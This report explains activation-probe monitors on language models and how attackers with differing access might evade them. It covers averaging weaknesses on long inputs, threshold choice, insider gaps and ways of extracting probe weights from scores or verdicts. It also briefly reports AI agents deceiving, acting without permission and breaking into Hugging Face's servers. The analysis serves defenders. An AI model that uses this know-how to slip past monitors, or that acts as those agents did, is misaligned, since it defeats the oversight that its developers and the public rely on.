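# Black-box and white-box threat models for evading latent-space monitors

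## What is a latent-space monitor, and what counts as evading it?

A latent-space monitor is a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to flag exchanges that appear harmful. Companies that offer language models to the public use these monitors to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Developers also train the models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that make the models comply. A monitor adds a second check that does not depend on the model refusing.

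Researchers with copies of both the model and the monitor have obtained harmful answers without triggering the monitor. Most people who might misuse a commercial model have neither, and can only send text through the provider's API and read the replies. How far the research findings apply to them depends partly on what the monitor computes and what counts as successful evasion.

### From activations to a decision

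A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called activations. They contain much information about the text, including things the text only implies, such as the user's likely occupation. But people can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They use a second language model to translate activations into sentences.

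Most latent-space monitors are much simpler than that. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and the plainest kind is linear. Developers collect texts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", run them through the model, and record the activations. They then fit a vector of weights, w, so that harmful texts come out with high values and harmless texts with low ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who work at Google DeepMind, take their activations from a single layer in the middle of the network. For a text of n tokens with activations x_1 to x_n, their baseline probe computes

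f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Here w·x_j is a dot product: multiply each number in the activation by its matching weight, then add up the results. The sum runs over all the tokens, and dividing by n gives the average. The monitor adds a constant b, which it also learned from the training data, and applies the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if

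σ(f + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold. Because σ only ever rises, the rule amounts to a cut-off on f itself. With b = 0, a threshold of 0.5 flags every text with f above 0, and a threshold of 0.99 flags those with f above about 4.6.

Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a fixed model's activations contain no information about harm that is absent from the text it has processed, because they are a deterministic function of that text. A probe therefore has no access to anything hidden, such as the model's intentions, and a reader with unlimited data and computation could always do at least as well from the text alone. The probe's advantage is practical, because the model has already interpreted the text and a small text classifier would need far more data or computation to do the same. The dependence on text also matters for evasion, since whoever writes the prompt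 indirectly determines the activations, though an outsider cannot see the resulting numbers.

### Averages and maxima

The average in the formula is a design choice with a well-known weakness. Suppose a request has ten tokens. Nine of them have a value w·x_j of −2, which points to harmlessness, and the seventh has a value of +8. If b = 0 and τ = 0.5, the verdict depends on how the monitor combines the ten values.

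| Rule for combining the values | Combined value | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten tokens | −1.0 | 0.27 | No |
| Highest mean of any five neighbouring tokens | 0.0 | 0.50 | No |
| Highest mean of any two neighbouring tokens | 3.0 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Maximum over single tokens | 8.0 | 0.9997 | Yes |

The mean dilutes the one suspicious token, and dilutes it more in longer texts. In a hundred-token text where the other ninety-nine tokens are at −2, the mean falls to −1.9 and the score to 0.13, while the maximum stays the same.

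Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long inputs, typically hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which a short harmful request sat beside large amounts of ordinary code. Their averaged linear probe missed 99% of these attacks. One of the probes that took a maximum over tokens missed none, but it also flagged 44% of harmless inputs of similar length, since a longer input has more tokens that can score high by chance. The design the team chose for further work takes the maximum over windows of ten tokens, with a learned weighting inside each window. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long inputs.

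Taking the maximum over many checks raises the chance of a false alarm. If one check raises a false alarm with probability p, then n independent checks raise at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Gao calculates that ten checks with a 5% false-alarm rate give a 40% chance. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the true figure for a real monitor with the same rate and number of checks could be anywhere between 5% and 50%.

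Monitors that check an answer while the model is still writing it face the same problem, because crossing the threshold once is enough to stop the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) addresses this by averaging over sixteen consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that it updates with each new value, so it needs to store only one number. For the ten tokens above, a running average that gives the old average and the new value equal weight peaks at about 3.0 on the seventh token, for a score of 0.95.

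They also changed the probe's training. Their labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for classifying that opening as harmless. Their version puts most of the weight on the tokens the probe already rates as most likely to be harmful, and almost none on the harmless opening.

### Where the threshold goes

Moving τ trades one kind of error for the other. In an invented example, ten harmless exchanges score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.72, and five harmful ones score 0.30, 0.55, 0.68, 0.85 and 0.96. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it does not flag.

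| Threshold τ | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% (3 of 10) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| 0.50 | 10% (1 of 10) | 20% (1 of 5) |
| 0.80 | 0% (0 of 10) | 60% (3 of 5) |

No threshold gets rid of both errors, since one harmless exchange scores 0.72 and one harmful exchange scores 0.30.

The error rates a provider can tolerate depend on its traffic. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day, a thousand of them harmful, and its monitor catches 800 of the thousand. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor also flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At 0.05%, it flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, and roughly one flag in seven is correct if it still catches 800 harmful ones. It would probably catch fewer, because the provider has to raise the threshold τ to lower the false positive rate.

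Real systems are in this range. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues generally set the thresholds in their comparisons so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Their final system flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial that began in December 2025. Kramár and colleagues built the preference for few false alarms into the formula they use to choose τ. It gives a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks.

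A high threshold makes evasion easier, because the attacker only needs an exchange that scores below τ, not one that scores as low as a typical harmless exchange. In the invented example, the harmful exchange with a score of 0.68 ranks above nine of the ten harmless ones but still passes at a threshold of 0.80.

This is also why a probe that ranks exchanges well may protect badly. Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in the material it works on. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instruction at least once in ten attempts. The sample was small, just under the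 minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, so the result shows that such a gap can occur but is weak evidence of how common it is. For the same reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided ordinary AUROC in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, and scored their probes only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Setting a strict threshold also takes data. Gao calculates that a developer who wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless examples. The same formula gives 2,995 examples for a rate of 0.1%. A provider with millions of users can easily collect that many. Academic test sets are often smaller, and a threshold set on a few hundred examples cannot represent a deployed one.

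### Why providers use probes, and where

Probes are attractive mainly because they take less computation than text classifiers. A text classifier is a separate model that has to process the prompt or response from the beginning, while a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed to answer the user. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku increases costs by about 25%.

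Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the computation needed for a linear probe and a text classifier, using Google's publicly available Gemma 3 models. They assume that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. The probe therefore needs about 21,000 times less computation than the classifier, and adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the main model. Kramár and colleagues find a similar order of magnitude for Gemini, where their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model needs to judge the same input.

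The all-layer probe missed only slightly more harmful answers than a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people Anthropic had paid to attack its systems. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The attackers had produced the stored exchanges against other defences, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the probe works against someone trying to evade it directly. Providers tend to pass whatever the probe flags to a slower, more accurate text classifier.

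Google's study informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The probes in that study check the user's input, but not the model's answer, for cyberattacks. Anthropic's system monitors both the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI also uses probes to catch its own AI agents when they deceive or act without permission. OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring. NDTV Profit's news report *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes them as tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. That setting is sensible because a flag only sends the case to an AI reviewer, and no customer loses an answer. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that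 the probes don't flag because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The most advanced training runs, and employees' use of the coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which is a model that examines text. Where the probes do operate, the model itself might evade them, which is a different problem from a user evading them with a prompt.

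"White-box" can describe either the monitor or the attacker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic that "white-box monitoring techniques" have become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. There, "white-box" describes what the monitor has access to. In discussions of evasion, it usually describes what the attacker has access to. A white-box attacker has the weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A white-box monitor can face a black-box attacker, and this is the normal situation for Gemini and Claude.

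### The two conditions of evasion

An exchange counts as evasion when the output is harmful and useful to the person who asked for it, and the monitor's score stays below τ. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A request for a bread recipe scores low, and a blunt request for dangerous help, made to a model with no refusal training, gets a useful answer but a high score. Latent-space monitoring is based on the hope that the two conditions are hard to meet together, because a model can hardly give detailed help with a dangerous task unless its activations reflect what the task is. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds against someone who is trying to evade the monitor.

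Experiments that check only the monitor's score will overcount evasions. Disguising a harmful request can change it so much that it is no longer harmful, and a probe that lets it through has then made no mistake. When Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on requests disguised by a language model, they therefore had an automated rater confirm that each response was actually harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a stricter standard. For each of eight target questions, language models list the points a detailed answer would contain. An answer counts as harmful only if it covers at least half as many of those points as the answer from a model without safeguards.

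The standard is this demanding because attacks often damage the answer. The same team took two attacks that had worked against an older defence, built from text classifiers, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult multiple-choice science questions under each. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question had four options, so guessing would yield 25%. An answer degraded that much is hardly worth having, even if the attacker gets it past the monitor. But accuracy differed widely between the two attacks, which the team took as a warning that others might do less damage.

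Both conditions involve some judgement. An answer with 40% of the points counts as a failed attack under the half-way rule, though it might still help someone who already knows the field. The Anthropic team counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, and acknowledged that this may understate the attackers' success, since a user could have read something useful before the flag. The second condition depends on the threshold τ. The invented exchange with a score of 0.68 evades the monitor at a threshold of 0.80 but is caught at 0.50, so an evasion rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

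## What can an attacker know and see?

An evasion rate also means little without a description of the attacker. Google's researchers have Gemini and its probes, so they can see how a probe scores any text, while a Gemini customer can't. Researchers usually call these attackers "white-box" and "black-box", but each term covers several facts that can vary separately. An attacker may have the model's weights, the monitor's weights, both or neither. They may know a lot or a little about the monitor's design and training data. After each attempt, they may see a score, a block or nothing.

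### The standard definitions

The usual reference, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST that sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data, training settings and, for language models, weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

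NIST lists what attackers can do separately from what they know. "Query access" means sending inputs and receiving outputs, and services differ in how much they return. "Model control" means being able to change the model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this, and so can a customer using a public fine-tuning service, even without seeing the weights.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the same terms by the access that outside evaluators, rather than attackers, have when they test models for AI companies. Black-box evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations, or the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. White-box access covers all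 activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the network would affect its output.

Charnock and colleagues put information about safeguards on a separate scale. At the low end, evaluators get a list of the safeguards in use. In the middle, they also learn the thresholds, architecture and error rates. At the top, they can use the classifiers directly and see the adversarial prompts used in safety training.

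The two schemes can classify the same person differently. Suppose a Gemini customer has read Google's paper on its probes. The customer's access to the model is black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definition, because reading a paper doesn't reveal activations. The customer is closer to grey-box by NIST's definition, because they know how part of the system works. An experiment on "black-box attackers" could therefore involve people who have never heard of the monitor or people who know its formula.

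The term "black-box" can also cover privileges that no customer has. Charnock and colleagues' black-box category includes access to models without refusal training and the ability to switch off the classifiers that screen prompts. Evaluators with these privileges still see only inputs and outputs, but if they obtain dangerous help with the classifiers off, the result is not evidence about the monitor.

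What an attacker can learn also depends on time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers have no such deadline, so a patient outsider might find weaknesses that a rushed evaluator with better access misses.

### The model's weights

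Someone with the model's weights can run the model on their own computer and record its activations for any text, which an API user can't do.

Some attackers have a level of access between black-box and white-box. Some APIs return the probabilities of next tokens, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these can reveal architectural details such as the length of the activation vectors. For a linear probe on one layer, that length tells an attacker how many weights the probe has, but not their values. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API changes its activations without seeing them. The provider then can't assume that the probe's error rates still hold, because the activations differ from those the probe was trained on.

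Even public weights may not match the deployed model exactly. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that host openly released models such as Qwen and Kimi. A host may fine-tune the model or store its weights at lower precision to save memory, so a customer's downloaded copy can compute slightly different activations from the host's.

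### The monitor's weights

The monitor's weights take up very little space. A linear probe on a single layer with 4,096 activations per token has 4,096 weights and one constant, or about 16 kilobytes at four bytes per number. But the probe is of little use to an attacker who can't run the model, because computing its score requires multiplying the weights by the model's activations, which the attacker doesn't have.

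A text classifier works without the model it monitors, so anyone with a copy can check how it classifies any prompt. Aremu and colleagues point out that the most widely used open text classifiers are available on public websites, so an attacker facing one of these already has an exact copy. An attacker facing a probe on a closed model, however, needs the weights of both the probe and the model to have an exact copy.

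An attacker who has only the model is better placed than one who has only the probe, because they can record the model's activations on harmful and harmless texts and train their own probe. This probe won't be identical to the provider's, and experiments are needed to show how much the difference matters.

### The monitor's design and training data

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It suits AI monitoring because, as Aremu and colleagues note, Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their classifier systems publicly. Google's paper gives the formulas for its probes and the weighting it uses to choose a threshold. Readers can learn the form of the rule from the paper, but not the values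 of w and τ in a deployed probe.

An ordinary probe has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense. Its weights depend largely on the model's activations and the probe's training data, so an attacker with the model and similar data might be able to approximate them. NIST describes a version of this position as a common grey-box assumption, in which the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data and knows which features the system uses. Keeping the probe's training data secret therefore matters more when the model's weights are public.

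Aremu and colleagues use a random direction in activation space as a key. They fine-tune the model so that harmful answers push its activations towards that direction, and the monitor measures how closely the activations line up with it. An attacker who knows the whole procedure can build another version, but its random direction will be different. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and for two random directions in d dimensions it is typically around 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is about 0.016, so the attacker's direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the provider's. This limits how well attacks on one version work on the other, though some still do.

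### What the attacker sees afterwards

Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.80 gives two attempts scores of 0.95 and 0.82. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the second attempt came close to evading the monitor. If the service only shows that it has blocked the answer, the two attempts look the same. If it flags them silently and lets the answers through, the attacker can't tell either attempt from one that scored 0.10. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the classifiers' responses as grey-box access, which ordinary customers don't normally have.

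An outsider sees only the combined behaviour of the probe, the model and any other classifier, and has to guess which one caused a request to be blocked or answered. If the provider passes flagged exchanges to a text classifier, an answer may get through because the probe didn't flag it or because the classifier overruled the probe. The model can also refuse for its own reasons.

Some sanctions come later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company identified and disrupted over six months, by users including suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic also banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Someone who loses an account days later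 may not know which exchange led to the ban. But they keep the answers they already have, so a delayed ban hinders a long hacking campaign more than it hinders someone who needs a single piece of information.

Aremu and colleagues study the case with no feedback at all. They measure evasion as

ε = Pr[ D(π, x) = 0 | x is harmful ]

where π is the prompt, x is the response, and D is 1 if the monitor flags the exchange and 0 if it doesn't. This is the miss rate, which they measure at a fixed false positive rate. Because the attacker never learns what D was, they can't use earlier attempts to improve ε on later ones. With visible blocks, they might.

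One company can use several of these approaches at once. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

### Adaptive and no-box attackers

Aremu and colleagues formally define an adaptive attacker for a family of monitors that share a design but have different keys. An attack is adaptive if the attacker, while preparing it, queries any monitor in the family and uses the score or decision to create or select prompts. It is non-adaptive if no output from these monitors has influenced it. A non-adaptive attacker can still use the model's responses, for instance by rewording a request after a refusal.

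A no-box adaptive attacker knows the design of the provider's monitor but can't query it, so they build a substitute with their own key and query that instead. A black-box adaptive attacker can also query the provider's monitor. Aremu and colleagues test only no-box attackers, so their results don't cover attackers who can see the deployed monitor's decisions.

"No-box" describes only the attacker's access to the monitor. The no-box attacker in the study has full information about the base model, can query the deployed model without limit, and has unlimited computing power. In the usual terms, this attacker has white-box access to the base model and black-box access to the deployed model.

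Visible blocks complicate these categories. A customer who sees that a monitor has stopped an answer and changes the next prompt because of it is using the deployed monitor's decision, which makes them a black-box adaptive attacker under the definition, even if they know nothing about activations. Unlike the no-box attacker, they get feedback from the deployed monitor but have no substitute model or monitor to practise on. It is hard to say in general which of the two is the greater threat.

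The definition also classes someone as non-adaptive if they read about a probe and write a prompt with it in mind but never test the prompt on any monitor, even though this would ordinarily count as adapting. NIST uses "adaptive" more loosely, for attacks that take account of the system's defences, but it includes them under white-box attacks. That category doesn't fit well for an API user who knows about the defences but doesn't have the weights.

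### Six realistic positions

The table applies these distinctions to people who might want harmful help from a model.

| Position | What they know or have | What they see | Does a monitor apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API user | Public information about the model | Answers, visible blocks, account bans | Yes, if the provider runs one |
| API user who knows the published design | The form of the monitor and perhaps its average error rates, but not its weights | The same as an ordinary user | Yes |
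| Customer of a hosted open-weight model with a private probe | The public model weights, which may differ slightly from the host's, but not the probe | Activations and gradients on their own copy; answers and any blocks from the host | Yes on the host's service, no on their own copy |
| Insider | Anything from a chat window to the weights of both model and monitor | Anything from answers to internal scores and logs | Depends on the company's internal settings |
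| Thief of the weights | The model, and the monitor if they stole that too | Everything the stolen model computes | No, on the stolen copy |
| Person running an open-weight model locally | The model, and any monitor its developer has published | Everything the model computes | Only if they choose to run one |

The last column matters most for someone running a model locally. A probe is a separate calculation on the activations, and the model can answer without it, so a person who controls the computer can leave the probe out. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News about open-weight models, "Those safeguards are gone." Evasion matters only where someone else operates the monitor. Researchers who evade a probe on their own copy of an open model could have gotten the harmful answer anyway, so the experiment is useful for what it suggests about monitors on other people's services.

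Even when a model's weights are public, people may still use a host because large models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. A host's monitor can therefore still stop people who lack the equipment or skill to run the model themselves.

How much this protects the public depends on what the open models can do. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and judged its safeguards to be weak and its hacking skills to be in the same class as those of Anthropic's own Mythos models. A would-be hacker with the right hardware may find it easier to use such a model than to evade the monitor on a closed one.

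Legitimate users sometimes choose open-weight models too. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Claude's safeguards blocked some of the company's efforts to investigate. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### Insiders

Insiders are the hardest group to place because their access varies widely. An engineer might be able to copy the weights, while a contractor might only be able to chat with the model. Insiders can also include a cloud provider's staff, since AI companies often run their models on the provider's machines.

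A failure at Anthropic shows that an insider can avoid a monitor without access to the model's weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), adds that about 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. A setting intended only for Anthropic's staff had turned off blocking and logging, so the monitoring systems received none of this traffic.

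Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. In April 2026, Anthropic also learned that several contractors had found a vulnerability and obtained an API key to models including Mythos Preview, one of the strongest at the time. Mythos Preview went about two weeks without the biological classifiers.

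Like ordinary customers, most of these contractors could see only the model's inputs and outputs. They would have counted as black-box users in a test of how well the classifiers resist black-box attacks, but they had no classifier to evade. A low miss rate in such a test applies only to the traffic that reaches the monitor.

### When weights become public or someone steals them

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers with suitable hardware can run the model without a monitor. Attackers who keep using a hosted version can now study the model's activations, though the host can still keep its probe private. NIST notes more generally that a developer's choice between releasing weights and offering an API affects what attackers can do.

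Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, but everyone else still has to use the API unless the thief publishes or sells the weights. The developer can train a new probe after the theft but can't get the weights back from the thief.

Current security at the leading companies probably keeps out most thieves, but not the most capable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 based on accounts from two people familiar with the matter. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that this rating suggests the companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks but are vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.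 *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that experts are urging stronger safeguards, greater government oversight and more investment.

Anthropic responded to the Financial Times report by calling for more investment against state-backed threats, and OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection. ProtoThema notes that tighter controls could also slow the companies' research, which gives them a reason not to tighten controls while they compete.

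For now, a few governments are the most likely thieves, and a monitor on the API would do little to stop them from using a stolen model. But once the developer releases a stronger model, the thief has to use the API to reach it and faces a monitor again, though the thief can now study the weights of an earlier model.

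## What do gradients and weights add?

An attacker with the weights of both the model and the monitor can calculate how the monitor's score would respond to a small change anywhere in the input, which an API user can't do. How much this helps depends on which weights the attacker has and how useful the calculation is when the input is text.

### What a gradient is

A slope is the change in an output per unit of change in one input. If raising an input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the slope is 3. A gradient is the list of slopes for all the inputs.

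Someone who can run a network but can't look inside it has to estimate each slope separately. With 4,096 inputs, that takes 4,097 runs, one at the starting point and one after nudging each input. Someone who has the network's weights can get all 4,096 slopes from one calculation that works backwards from the output and takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

A linear probe computes w·x + b for a token with activation x, then applies the function σ to turn that value into a score s. The gradient of w·x + b with respect to x is w for every text. Including σ multiplies this gradient by s(1 − s), which shrinks it but leaves its direction unchanged. More complicated probes have gradients that vary from one text to another.

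### From text to activations, and from activations to a score

That gradient is with respect to activations, but attackers choose only the text. The model's weights determine the activations a text produces, and the probe's weights determine the score those activations receive.

To find how the score responds to the input, the attacker has to combine the slope from input to activations with the slope from activations to score. Suppose a model has two activations and the probe has weights w = (3, −1). If raising some input number by one unit raises the first activation by 0.2 and the second by 0.5, the probe's value changes by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. An attacker with only the model knows the 0.2 and the 0.5 but can't tell whether the value goes up or down, because with w = (1, −3) the same change would lower it by 1.3. An attacker with only the probe knows w but doesn't know how the input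 affects the activations.

Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters has more than six million times as many weights as a linear probe on 4,096 activations. Once the model's weights are public, the provider's only remaining secrets are the probe's weights w and bias b, the threshold, and a few design choices, such as which layer the probe reads.

Even w is less of a secret than its number of entries suggests, because two very different vectors can give nearly the same scores. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes for toxic language on a small Gemma model, each with a different set of 500 examples. The probes' vectors had low cosine similarity. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning of the model, two groups of these probes still separated toxic from non-toxic responses about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.957. The experiment used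 only one random seed, so the exact figures could easily change with another.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which studies how Llama 3.3 70B represents true and false statements. The model's activation vectors have 8,192 numbers, but in their data the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 directions. If activations hardly vary in some direction, a probe's weight in that direction hardly affects how it ranks texts. For example, two probes might agree perfectly on 100 coordinates and have unrelated weights of similar size on the other 8,092. Their cosine similarity would be around 0.01, but if the activations varied only in those 100 coordinates, the probes would rank every text identically.

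A version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the data varies more avoids this problem. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the team's probes worked on other datasets, while the ordinary version accounted for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the relationship is so close when the two classes are the same size and their probe values follow bell curves.

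An attacker with the model therefore only has to approximate w in the directions that matter. But text written to evade a monitor might push activations in directions that are rare in ordinary text, where two probes that agree on ordinary text could disagree.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose the attacker tries to work out w from the monitor's yes/no verdicts. If w has 4,096 coordinates stored at 8 bits each, it contains 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits. Each verdict gives at most one bit, because at best it rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so determining w takes at least 32,768 verdicts. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) finds the minimum number of queries for recovering hidden numbers from an API in the same way, by dividing the total information by the most that one query can reveal.

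| What one query returns | Most it can reveal | Fewest queries to pin down w |
|---|---|---|
| A yes/no verdict | 1 bit | 32,768 |
| A score with 8 bits of precision | 8 bits | 4,096 |
| The probe's gradient, with 8 bits per coordinate | 32,768 bits | 1 |

A verdict usually reveals less than the one bit assumed in the table, because it reveals a full bit only if "flagged" and "not flagged" are equally likely. If the monitor flags 1% of an attacker's queries, each verdict reveals about 0.08 bits on average, and the minimum number of queries rises to about 400,000.

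Numerical scores reveal much more than predicted classes. Each exact score gives an equation in the weights w and bias b, so d + 1 scores are enough to recover a probe with d weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) confirmed this for small logistic regression models, which have the same formula as a linear probe. Copying one exactly took 41 queries on average. When the service returned only the predicted class, an effective attack took about 2,050 queries, or 50 times as many.

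In most of those experiments, the attacker could choose the classifier's input directly. A latent-space monitor's input is the model's activations, but an API user can only choose text. Each equation contains the activations x, which someone without the model's weights doesn't know. So even if a service published exact scores, an ordinary customer could not work out w from them.

The figure of 32,768 is most relevant to someone who has the model but not the probe, such as a customer of a company that hosts an open-weight model. It is probably too high for that person. If only 100 directions matter, 8 bits for each comes to 800 bits, and the customer can identify those directions by recording activations on their own copy of the model.

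### Evasion needs only one miss

An attacker can evade a monitor without knowing w. They need only one text that gets past it, and the bit count doesn't set a minimum on the effort needed to find one. If a monitor misses 5% of some kind of harmful request, about one attempt in twenty gets past it, however long w is. Keeping w secret did almost nothing to protect Google's averaged linear probe on very long inputs, where it missed nearly every attack.

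An attacker who knew every coordinate of w would still have to find words that produce both low-scoring activations and a useful answer.

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than learning it. For some classifiers, the number of queries needed to map the boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, while finding a single undetected input takes only polynomially many. They assumed that the attacker could query any combination of features, but acknowledged that a real attacker would have to find an actual object, such as an email, with those features, which is generally difficult. For a latent-space monitor, the features are activations, and the difficulty is finding text that produces the right ones.

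Gradients also reduce the number of queries a search needs, at least in mathematical problems simple enough to analyse. The usual test case is a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl, so a search can't get stuck in a false bottom. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, considered how many queries it takes, in the worst case, to find the lowest point of such a function in d dimensions to a given accuracy. The number grows in proportion to d with gradients, but Kerger proved that it grows roughly as d² with function values alone, even if those values are exact and the searcher has unlimited computing power. For d = 4,096, d² is 4,096 times d, though the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the real ratio could be quite different.

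The reason seems to be that a gradient contains d numbers, while a function value is only one. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (Basu, Kerger and Molinaro, 2025) studies a related problem, finding a point inside an unknown convex region. Standard methods take about d steps and use d numbers at each, or about d² numbers in total. The paper proves that a searcher who gets this information one bit at a time needs order d² queries. A gradient saves queries by providing more information in each one, but it doesn't much reduce the total information needed.

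Numeric scores don't always help a searcher more than yes/no answers, though. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) found that when function values are noisy, a searcher who only learns which of two points has the lower value makes progress at the same rate as one who sees the values. Seeing only whether a text was blocked is less helpful than such a comparison, because it doesn't show which of two blocked texts came closer to passing.

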